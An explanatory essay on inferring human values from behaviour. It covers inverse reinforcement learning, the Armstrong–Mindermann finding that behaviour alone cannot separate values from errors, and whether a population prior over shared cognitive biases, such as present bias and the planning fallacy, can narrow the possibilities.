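# Shared human cognitive biases as a prior for inferring individual values

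## Why does behavior not reveal what a person values?

Researchers in value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, try to build machines that infer what people want, mainly from their behavior. They rely on behavior because nobody can write down everything that matters to a person, whereas records of people driving, buying and writing are plentiful. But people make mistakes, and a machine that treats every action as a sign of what the person wanted will learn her mistakes along with her values, then help her make more of them.

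Psychologists have described many errors that large numbers of people make in the same direction. One proposed remedy is for a learner to correct for these shared errors when interpreting one person's behavior, and to treat what remains as evidence of her values. How much this might help depends on how much her behavior alone leaves uncertain about her values.

The usual method for learning values from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a lot of reward. In IRL, the algorithm receives the behavior and searches for the reward function behind it. Economists have long done something similar. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard econometric model of how people choose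 over time and a common version of IRL are the same model.

### The planner and the reward function

Suppose a student plans on Monday to finish an essay by Friday. She tells a friend about the plan and keeps her evenings free, but spends most of them watching a series and has nothing to hand in on Friday. She may have wanted the grade and misjudged how long an essay takes, or she may have wanted to watch the series more and told her friend about the plan because she enjoys announcing plans. Everything she did is consistent with both explanations.

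Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem into a formalism. A person moves through a set of states and takes an action in each. Her policy, π, lists what she would do in every state, including states she will never reach. Her reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. Between the two stands a planner, p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of her intelligence and all of her errors and limits. When

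$$p(R) = \pi$$

the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of her policy, and the learner's task is to find the right decomposition among all those that fit.

The formalism covers more than the example suggests. A state can include the whole history up to that moment, so the student's policy can depend on what happened to her last year. Speech is also an action, so her answer when asked what she wanted is one more entry in π. The learner still needs assumptions about her planner to decide whether "I really meant to finish it" is a report, an excuse or self-deception.

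### Noise and bias

Most IRL methods avoid the question of the planner by assuming one. The simplest assumption is that people choose optimally, which makes the student a person who did not care about her essay. A more forgiving assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely and all error is noise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

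$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A(s,a'))}$$

Here A(s, a) measures how far action a in state s falls short of the best action, counting later consequences, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If writing is one unit better than watching, a student with β = 0 still chooses at random between them, while one with β = 1 writes on about 73 percent of evenings and one with β = 3 on about 95 percent.

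A learner can run the formula backwards to infer the student's values from her choices, but the inference can be wrong. Suppose that over a term she watches instead of writing on four evenings out of five. The odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is about 1.39, so at β = 1 the learner concludes that watching is better for her than writing by 1.39 units. Another term of the same choices makes the learner more confident, but the conclusion is false if she cares a good deal about her degree and gives far too little weight to anything more than a day away.

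A systematic bias is a departure from the best choice in a predictable direction. With enough observations, a learner can average out random noise, but a bias keeps pushing choices the same way, so it looks exactly like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann mention inconsistency over time and loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains) among hundreds of others. They add the effects of limited capacity, such as forgetting, short planning horizons and false beliefs.

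The noise in the Boltzmann model has two interpretations. Econometricians derive the formula by assuming that each time a person chooses, there is a shock to her payoffs that she sees and the observer does not. On this interpretation, the student who watches on Tuesday had a reason to and made no error. Machine learning researchers derive the same formula by assuming that she randomizes, with a bonus for keeping her choices varied. The two interpretations make the same predictions, so, as Kang points out, no record of states and actions could distinguish them.

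### What remains open when the planner is known

If the learner does know the planner, behavior still leaves the reward function partly open, though the gap is narrow and mostly harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not change which behavior is best. Nor does potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

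$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any function that gives each state a number and γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The effect is like crediting the student with points when she enters the library and taking them back when she leaves. Along any path the extra terms cancel until only the one for the starting state remains, so every course of action from the same start gains or loses the same total.

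For a Boltzmann-like planner that also looks ahead, shaping is the only source of ambiguity. Kang restates a 2002 result by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar that two reward functions produce the same behavior if and only if they differ by a shaping term. One anchor per state, meaning an outside fact that ties behavior to values, is then enough to remove the ambiguity. If the learner knows what a single action in each state is worth, the policy, the discount rate and the way actions lead from state to state determine the rest of the reward function. In a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is the cost of a new engine.

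Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. In their test, the data are a function f of the reward function, and whatever the learner wants to compute is another function g. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that agree on f also agree on g. Ambiguity from shaping is therefore harmless to a learner who wants only the best policy, because all the remaining reward functions have the same best policies. The reward function is partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data only narrow it to a set, but the learner would do the same thing for the student whichever member of the set it used.

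Some ambiguity about a rational agent comes from having seen her in too few settings, and it shrinks as we see her in more. Observing the student when the deadline is a month away, or when the internet is down, would rule out some explanations.

All of these results take the planner as given, and they depend heavily on that assumption. In the Boltzmann formula, the reward enters only multiplied by β, so doubling every reward while halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. That change is harmless, but in a one-off choice, reversing the signs of β and every reward also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, and the inferred values become the opposite of the original ones. Everyone who fits the model rules out a negative β, which is a sensible assumption about people but not one that comes from the observed behavior.

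### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. They give it the complete policy and a perfect model of the environment, so further observation could add nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

Let p be a planner that returns the student's policy π whatever reward function it is given. With p as the planner, both loving good grades and hating them fit everything she has done or would ever do. Her behavior rules out planners that could not produce it from any reward function, but it does not rule out any reward function.

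Put in terms of probability, a learner who wants to judge how well the values R explain the behavior π has to compute

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and the last factor, the probability of each planner, is missing. Without it the sum has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's old point that no set of facts about what is the case yields a conclusion about what ought to be, unless somebody adds a premise.

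Three decompositions do particular damage, because anyone can build them from the policy itself:

- The pair (p_π, 0) joins a planner that is indifferent to reward with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The student has no values and simply does what she does.
- The pair (p_g, R_π) joins a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She wanted each evening exactly as it went, and wanted to miss the deadline.
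- The pair (−p_g, −R_π) negates both parts. Her reward function now charges her for everything she does, and her planner seeks out the lowest reward on offer, so that she fails herself at every step.

The last of these generalizes. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function R the way p would treat −R. If (p, R) fits her behavior, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel. So the true account of the student always has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which she wants the opposite of what she actually wants and is as bad at getting it as she is good at getting what she actually wants.

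The same action can fit opposite values even when the person acts sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. If she wants his money, she has reasoned from the cards and expects to win. If she wants Bob, and hopes to charm him by letting him win a large pot, she has reasoned from his manner and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives in that hand, and her call is sensible under either one given what she believes, so it doesn't reveal which she has. Examining the procedure by which she decides might reveal it, provided the observer could tell which parts represent the cards and which represent Bob. Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice, but only because an observer already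 assumes a good deal about what people are like.

### What the ignorance costs

A helper that does not know the student's values might still hope to find a cautious course that does tolerably well whatever they are. There is a limit to how well this can go. Define the regret of a policy π, given a reward function R, as the difference between the best attainable value and the value that π achieves:

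$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on regret for a robot whose reward signal may be faulty in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to human behavior, which they treat as a corrupted version of ideal behavior. Under the bound, every policy has some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could incur under any reward function.

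The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. A policy's reward under −R is the negative of its reward under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes under R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half that difference. For example, suppose a helper is planning a person's next four evenings, and either each evening of work is worth +1 and each evening of television −1, or the reverse. If the helper arranges four evenings of work, its regret is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. If it splits the evenings evenly, its regret is 4 in either case, and no arrangement has a lower maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar, later theorem about the share of attainable value lost, with a two-state example in which the best a policy can do is to alternate.

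This worst-case bound applies to a learner with no grounds for preferring one reward function to another, and any real grounds weaken it. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since they had allowed every possible corruption. Their next theorem is more sobering. They limit the corruption to two of n states, make the environment easy to move around in, and give the learner a prior over the possibilities. In some cases, a learner that tries to correct for the corruption still loses 1 − 1/n per step, where 1 is the best reward available. With ten states, that is a loss of 0.9. The learner fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupted, even though it knows there are few.

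### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists often face a similar excess of hypotheses, and they deal with it by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that this preference would not weed out the decompositions above as contrived. They measure the simplicity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving the weight for each extra bit.

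Only part of the argument is proven. That part starts from the fact that any decomposition yields the policy in one simple step, applying the planner to the reward function, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs can be built from the policy with a few extra symbols, so their complexity is within a small constant, c, of that of the simplest decomposition. By the same reasoning, (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally complex, since a pair of minus signs adds almost no complexity.

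These results depend on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which the true decomposition is written as "0" and everything else takes a million symbols, so the theorems cover only languages in which the basic operations are short. Defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

Changing the measure of simplicity does little to solve the problem. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs as fast as the policy does. It does not rule out the other two pairs either, if planners can access the reward function's code. Penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner, and penalizing only the reward function's complexity favors the zero reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but using the indifferent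 pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest would meet that requirement.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the reasonable decomposition, the one that people would accept as a fair account of the person, is appreciably more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with qualitative arguments. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that they cite, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers offered different prices for goods depending on those digits, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The decomposition also has to specify what counts as rational, which people disagree about. And nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behavior in several thousand years of trying.

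The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this part of the argument in 2019. He pointed out that because human behavior is very complex, the reasonable decomposition might also be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each of them contains the policy, and the shortest description of the policy would go through the true planner and reward function. He also thought that the argument proves too much. A physicist could explain the history of the universe by an empty starting point and a law that lists everything that happens, or by a starting point that contains the whole history and a law that does nothing. Physicists are not troubled by these degenerate theories, and if simplicity rules them out, it might also rule out the degenerate pairs for a learner of values.

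Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy. Splitting the policy into values and errors is a further step, which even a learner with unlimited data and computing power would have to take. The reasonable decomposition also contains information that the degenerate ones lack, for example, that paying more because of irrelevant digits is a mistake but paying more for better chocolate is not. If no short program can extract this information from the policy, the reasonable decomposition must be longer than the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo replied that whether such a program exists was the point in dispute. Armstrong agreed that one might exist, but took the failure to find one so far as evidence against it. He also accepted that this half of his argument had much weaker formal support than the other.

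Kokotajlo's criticism of the conjecture seems right, but it helps less than one might hope. Even if the reasonable decomposition is the simplest, it is simpler than the degenerate ones by at most c bits. The prior then favors it by at most 32 to 1 if c is 5, but the margin could be overwhelming if c is 50, and c depends on the programming language. Observing the person further would not widen the margin, since all of these decompositions predict her behavior perfectly. The mirror image is even harder to rule out. Kokotajlo thought that a search for simple theories would find the plain version before the version with a needless twist, but here neither version is clearly the twisted one. An instruction to find the minimum is as short as an instruction to find the maximum, and a list of what someone dislikes is as short as a list of what she likes. Kokotajlo also suspected that simplicity would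 be insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a human mind may have many components, with no label to mark which of them are the values.

### A perfect predictor is not enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion less formally. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It must produce any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and very hard even when the human is making simple decisions in a toy world.

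These terms are deliberately generous, so that neither a shortage of data nor slow computers can be the obstacle. Engineers improve their models by making them more accurate, but accuracy is no guide here. A perfectly accurate model of the student predicts that she will miss the deadline, and a machine that acts on that model in her place will miss it too. Such imitation is enough for some purposes. To do better than she does, the machine needs information about which parts of her behavior to keep and which to correct. The error model, which in Christiano's words "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," is the only source of that information.

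He did not expect such a model to be easy to write. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproductive success. Reproductive success is perhaps the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimizes, but it is plainly not what the student wants from her week. He saw more promise in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a crude model of error is enough. A crude model would not be enough for tasks like designing a city or running a company.

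Observing behavior cannot show what counts as a value and what counts as an error. A learner needs a premise about that, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They do not think a learner needs many, and they hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards would let it infer the rest from data. People make similar inferences every day. When the student's friend hears on Friday that there is no essay, the friend does not seriously consider that the student has no values or longs to fail. The friend can usually make a fair guess about what the student wanted, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to priors that people share.

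## How could common patterns of error narrow the possibilities?

Most people would interpret the missed deadline much as the student's friend does, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann think the priors behind this agreement are assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like.

A learner might use such assumptions too. Under this proposal, it would start with a population prior, a probability distribution over planners that describes how errors vary among people. It would then interpret the missed deadline in light of common errors such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's work will take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example of a graduate student who expects a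 paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. A learner that accounts for the planning fallacy can infer that he wanted to finish. But if it attributes the delay to a different error, giving too much weight to the near future, it might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

### Interpreting others as like ourselves

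The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar problem in his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", which imagines an interpreter working out an unknown language from scratch. The interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker accepts as true, but that depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards and work out the meanings from there.

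Charity implies, oddly, that if the student was right about how long an essay takes, she knew the consequences of spending her evenings watching television. In the same year, Richard Grandy proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should look for the account that connects a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings in much the same way as the interpreter's own are connected. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. In the garden, out of Paul's sight, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. Charity favors taking Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes his remark true. Grandy preferred to attribute to Paul a mistake that anyone might have made rather than knowledge he had no way of getting.

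David Lewis gave the problem a more systematic form in 1974, in an essay with the same title as Davidson's. He started from all the physical facts about a man named Karl and asked what would determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. His constraints included that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what Karl does, and that they should be roughly those we would have had with his evidence and upbringing, allowing for errors his circumstances might understandably have led him into. Lewis was confident that such constraints would yield a single answer. If someone showed him two solutions that perfectly met every known constraint, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

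### From shared assumptions to a prior over planners

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post that returns to Alice and Bob's poker game, Armstrong came closer than these philosophers to offering a procedure that a machine could run. He argued that different observers interpret Alice's behavior using much the same assumptions. People tend to agree on whether someone is angry, for instance, and they tend to agree that being drunk impairs rationality. Armstrong proposed extracting these shared assumptions because a machine that had them could learn anyone's values, whereas learning Alice's values would not enable it to infer Bob's.

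A commenter objected that this saves work without making the problem easier. Behavior alone doesn't determine how people infer each other's values, just as it doesn't determine the values themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier than extracting the values, but thought a learner could do both if it could look inside the mind and see how people model a situation and which outcomes they label as better or worse. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do this within ten years.

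Other commenters suggested that the shared assumptions may come from people simulating others, using their own minds as a model. A friend who would herself have underestimated the essay then reproduces the student's error without needing a theory of it. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post on ways around the impossibility result, describes this as a strong implicit prior. As evidence, the commenter says that people have much more trouble inferring the goals of someone whose brain works unusually.

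An ability like this would be specific to our species. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that the way we assess motives is a product of human evolution and could not come from logic alone. It can fail radically on non-humans, and weakening it to avoid those failures would cause more errors about people. Humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives no matter how much information they had.

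Simulation also makes it harder to learn from one person at a time. In a group of five people who know each other well, much of what one member does may depend on her simulations of the other four. A commenter suggested it might be easier to observe the whole group and learn "human universals" and "human specifics" together, and compared this to meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related problems so it can solve a new one from little data.

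Shah and colleagues also suggested meta-learning, after experiments with simulated people. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he could not formalize this assumption, because a planner that follows one rule in one environment and an unrelated rule in the next is still technically a single planner. In practice, they used one network for every task. Since neural networks tend toward simple solutions, the assumption worked like a simplicity prior over planners.

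A shared planner did not remove the sign flip, in which a person who minimizes the opposite reward function behaves identically. When the network started from random settings, plans based on the inferred rewards earned close to zero reward on average. The researchers needed a further constraint and tried two: tasks whose goals they knew, and the assumption that people are close to optimal. They also thought it a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias across many tasks. They suggested that future work use meta-learning to learn a prior over planners, which would let planners differ between tasks or people but still resemble each other.

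A prior over planners might also come from theory. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power, at least in the environments of our ancestors. If so, researchers could in principle work out which shortcuts to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness, which they said is certainly false.

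### A population of planners

Statisticians would express the proposal as a hierarchical model, in which each person's characteristics are random draws from distributions for the whole population. For person i,

$$p_i \sim F, \qquad R_i \sim G, \qquad \pi_i = p_i(R_i)$$

Here F is the population prior over planners, G is a distribution over reward functions, and the symbol ∼ means "is a random draw from." F and G may have unknown features of their own, such as the average strength of a bias, which the learner tries to estimate from many people. For one person with a record of choices D, Bayes' rule gives

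$$P(p, R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid p(R))\,F(p)\,G(R)$$

when planners and reward functions vary independently. The first factor on the right measures how well the pair predicts her choices. If two decompositions (p, R) and (p′, R′) produce the same policy, they predict her choices equally well, so this factor cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{P(p, R \mid D)}{P(p', R' \mid D)} = \frac{F(p)\,G(R)}{F(p')\,G(R')}$$

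The population prior can therefore distinguish between explanations that behavior alone cannot. F can give almost no probability to planners that systematically seek the worst outcome, which makes the student's mirror image very improbable. A commenter under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* doubted that anyone could distinguish a business owner who pursues profit from one who wants losses and is perfectly bad at getting them. Someone replied that anyone who claimed to have met the second owner would probably be wrong, since people generally try to get what they want. F can also rule out the indifferent planner, because people change what they do when their goals change.

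The record D does not appear on the right-hand side of the last equation, so the learner's odds between two such explanations will stay where they started, even after it watches the person for a lifetime.

### Errors and values need separate priors

A prior over errors cannot exclude every degenerate explanation. F could make the greedy planner improbable, but the reward function that gives the student the maximum reward for whatever she does also fits a student who plans ahead and gives too little weight to the future. She would still act exactly as she does, because each action is rewarded immediately and does not reduce her later rewards. Knowing how people discount the future therefore does not rule out this reward function. The learner also needs G, which can assign very little probability to values that match a person's every movement.

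The two priors carry different risks. A learner with a prior over errors but no strong prior over values can conclude that someone wants something rare. A strong prior over values pulls the learner's conclusions about each person toward what other people want. If G is too strong, the learner will mistake an unusual but deliberate choice for an error.

Knowing a person's values can help reveal their errors. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the learner already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

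Data about other people could supply some of this knowledge. Spotify, for instance, uses such data to predict whether a listener will enjoy a band she has never heard. De Font-Reaulx expects this to work less well for values that depend on highly personal circumstances, and not at all for outcomes without precedent. He relies more on how values depend on each other. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health.

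In de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 units and believes a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. If she does not care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 6 units to her. This structure could make G more than a list of average tastes, but F is still needed because the calculation uses Miriam's beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless.

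### One choice with two unknowns

A small example shows how much a prior over errors can contribute. A woman can give up something now in exchange for a good that she will receive next month. The good is worth v units to her, but when she decides, she multiplies its worth by b, the weight that she gives to later things. We assume that the delay itself does not matter, so any b below 1 is an error. She accepts the exchange when the price is no more than b·v, and it turns out that she will give up at most 70 units. The learner therefore knows that

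$$b \cdot v = 70$$

If she has no bias, b is 1 and the good is worth 70. If b is 0.7, it is worth 100, and if b is 0.35, it is worth 200. She would accept and refuse the same offers in all three cases.

Suppose the learner knows that b lies between 0.6 and 0.8 for people in general, and that she is typical. Then v lies between 87.5 (70/0.8) and 116.7 (70/0.6). A learner that assumed she was rational would have estimated v at 70. With the population prior, the learner can infer that this estimate is too low by between 17.5 and 46.7.

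This might be enough for a helper to act on. If the helper could get her the good for 80 units, she would gain at least 7.5 units from the exchange, even though she would refuse it herself. At a price of 130, she would lose whatever her b is. At 100, she could gain or lose, depending on where in the range her b lies. By the test Skalse and colleagues propose, the remaining ambiguity is harmless at 80 and 130 but not at 100.

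More observations help only up to a point. Suppose each observation measures b·v with a random error of typically 10 units in either direction. If the learner averages many observations, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of their number.

| Observations | b·v, within one standard error | v, if b is between 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 to 80 | 75.0 to 133.3 |
| 100 | 69 to 71 | 86.3 to 118.3 |
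| 10,000 | 69.9 to 70.1 | 87.4 to 116.8 |
| Unlimited | 70 | 87.5 to 116.7 |

The first hundred observations remove most of the uncertainty from noise. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about b, and more observations of the same kind do not reduce it.

### Why the prior does not wash out

Two people who start with different priors about a person's values can disagree forever, however much data they see. In many other statistical problems, the prior matters less as data accumulate. For example, two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, provided that neither began by ruling out the truth.

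To see why, let f(b) be the learner's prior density for b. Suppose that it has no idea of the scale of v and uses a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to a value between 50 and 100 as to one between 100 and 200. The density of this prior is proportional to 1/v. If b and v are independent, their joint density is

$$p(b, v) \propto \frac{f(b)}{v}$$

The choices depend only on the product, so write θ = b·v and replace v with θ/b. For a fixed b, a small change in θ corresponds to a change in v that is 1/b times as large, which adds a factor of 1/b to the density:

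$$p(b, \theta) \propto f(b) \cdot \frac{b}{\theta} \cdot \frac{1}{b} = \frac{f(b)}{\theta}$$

The two factors of b cancel. What remains is a function of b times a function of θ, so the two are independent, and learning about θ reveals nothing about b. Since the data D bear only on θ,

$$p(b \mid D) = f(b)$$

however much data the learner collects. A log-uniform prior over all positive numbers does not add up to a finite total, so in practice the learner would limit v to some range. The result then holds, for all practical purposes, as long as the range extends well beyond the values that the data and f(b) allow.

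With other priors on v, the learner's belief about b can change. Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. With the log-uniform prior on v, the learner's average estimate of v is about 101. Suppose instead it believes most people value the good at about 90, with a standard deviation of 5. Its estimate of v then falls to about 92, and its estimate of b rises to about 0.76. The learner now infers that this woman is more patient than average because of its assumption about what other people want. Another learner with the same record and a different G would reach a different conclusion, and the two could not find out which was right by observing more choices of this kind.

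The econometrician Dale Poirier set out the general pattern in 1998. Suppose the data depend on a quantity θ but not, once θ is fixed, on another quantity λ. Then

$$p(\lambda \mid \theta, D) = p(\lambda \mid \theta)$$

For any given θ, the data don't change the learner's beliefs about λ. They can change its overall beliefs about λ only because its prior connects λ to θ. For example, if the learner assumes that people who value the good highly also tend to be patient, it will treat a high b·v as evidence of a high b. Records of b·v cannot confirm that assumption, even if they cover a million people. As the data accumulate, the learner's beliefs about λ settle on what its prior already implied for the true θ.

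Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2012 that Bayesian intervals and frequentist confidence intervals differ in partially identified models, although they nearly coincide in ordinary problems with plenty of data. A frequentist interval has to allow for every value that the assumptions permit, so it covers the whole range of those values and slightly more. A Bayesian interval tends to lie inside that range because the prior makes some values more probable than others.

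In the example, if b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, a 90 percent Bayesian interval for v runs from 88.6 to 114.8. The interval contains the true v exactly when b lies between 0.61 and 0.79, which is the case for 90 percent of people if the population prior is accurate. But for a woman whose b is 0.605, the good is worth 115.7, and the interval will exclude this value however long the learner observes her. Being right about 90 percent of the population therefore does not guarantee that the learner will eventually be right about her.

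The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian. With a proper prior, the learner can always calculate a probability for each possible v and choose the action with the best expected result. A helper that has to act today is better off with these probabilities than knowing only that b·v is 70.

Narrowing the possibilities is weaker than strictly identifying v. Once the learner knows that b·v is 70, the prior over b determines how precisely it can know v. If everyone's b were exactly 0.7, v would be identifiable, and the learner could deduce that it is 100. If b can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, v is only partially identified, and its highest possible value is a third larger than its lowest because the same is true of b. If b ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, v could be anywhere between 77.8 and 233.3. If the prior gives even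 a tiny probability to every b between 0 and 1, every v above 70 remains possible, though most of these values may be very improbable.

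## Is it enough that everyone errs in the same way?

Much of the learner's remaining uncertainty about the delayed good came from differences in how much weight people give to later things. Suppose that people don't differ in this way, and that a single planner turns everyone's values into behavior. This strongest version of the proposal makes the learner's task much easier, but it still isn't enough to infer each person's values.

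Ana, Beth and Carla can each give up something now for a good that arrives next month, and all three multiply its worth by the same weight, b. The most that they will give up is 35, 70 and 140 units. The learner does not know b, so it has to choose between rows such as these:

| Shared weight b | Worth to Ana | Worth to Beth | Worth to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
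| 0.5 | 70 | 140 | 280 |

In every row the good is worth twice as much to Beth as to Ana, so the learner can compare the women without knowing what the good is worth to any of them. With n women, it has n observations and n + 1 unknowns. If each woman had her own b, there would be 2n unknowns. Sharing b reduces the number of missing facts from n to one, so if the learner is told that the good is worth 100 to Beth, it can work out what the good is worth to everyone else. Observing more women can't replace that fact, because each woman adds one unknown along with one observation.

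### What a shared planner rules out

In the example, the learner knows everything about the planner except one number. In general, a shared planner could be any function p that satisfies

$$p(R_i) = \pi_i \quad \text{for every person } i$$

If two people share a planner but have different policies, it can't be the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever people value. If one student would hand in her essay and another, in the same circumstances, would watch a series, their reward functions must differ, since the reward function is the planner's only input.

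This conclusion may well be false, because the student who finished may want the same things as the other and be better at judging how long an essay takes. A learner that assumes the same planner for everyone cannot represent that possibility, so it will mistake a difference in skill for a difference in values.

Assuming that everyone errs in the same way also doesn't narrow the possible values by much. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any values fit any behavior extends easily from one person to a population. We can assign each person any reward function, as long as people with different policies get different ones, and a single planner will fit them all by returning π₁ for R₁, π₂ for R₂ and so on. The student who finished may want good grades and the other television, or the reverse, or one may want to play the violin and the other to live by the sea. The assumption only rules out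 identical reward functions for people with different policies, and a difference in the ninth decimal place is enough to satisfy it.

A planner that works from a list looks contrived, and a learner with a taste for simple planners would reject it. The greedy planner is not contrived, and it also works for everyone at once. If each person's reward function pays her for whatever she does, then

$$p_g(R_{\pi_i}) = \pi_i \quad \text{for every person } i$$

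and nobody ever makes a mistake. Since this works for any collection of policies, no behavior could show that people do not share a planner, unless the learner limits what planners and values can be like.

The sign flip survives too:

$$(-p)(-R_i) = p(R_i) = \pi_i \quad \text{for every person } i$$

In this interpretation, everyone wants the opposite of what they really want and fails in the same way. Assuming shared biases brings one improvement. The learner can no longer reverse one person's values without reversing everyone else's, unless it goes back to a contrived planner. If it can find out whether it has one person's values reversed, it also knows this for everyone else.

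Pooling also counts against the greedy explanation if the learner prefers short descriptions and describes each person's values separately. Suppose the true planner takes 1,000 bits to describe, one person's values take 100, and there is no shorter way to describe her behavior. For one person, the true explanation takes 1,100 bits, and the greedy one takes about as many because its reward function must include both her values and her errors. For 50 people, the true explanation takes 6,000 bits and the flipped one takes about the same, but the greedy one takes about 55,000 because it describes the same errors 50 times.

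The same arithmetic can mislead the learner about values that everyone shares. Let C be the part of the reward function that makes people avoid pain. Take C out of everyone's values and build it into the planner, so that

$$p'(R) = p(R + C), \qquad R'_i = R_i - C$$

The new planner and values produce the same behavior as before, since p′(R′ᵢ) = p(Rᵢ). In this version nobody minds pain, but everyone is biased toward avoiding it. This description is also shorter, because it contains C once instead of once per person. A learner therefore cannot assume that what people share is error and what differs between them is value.

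### Three possible anchors

Even with data pooled from many people, the learner needs a further assumption or another source of information to tell their shared biases apart from their values. It might assume that people are close to optimal, watch them do tasks whose goals it knows, or use what they say or approve of as a second signal.

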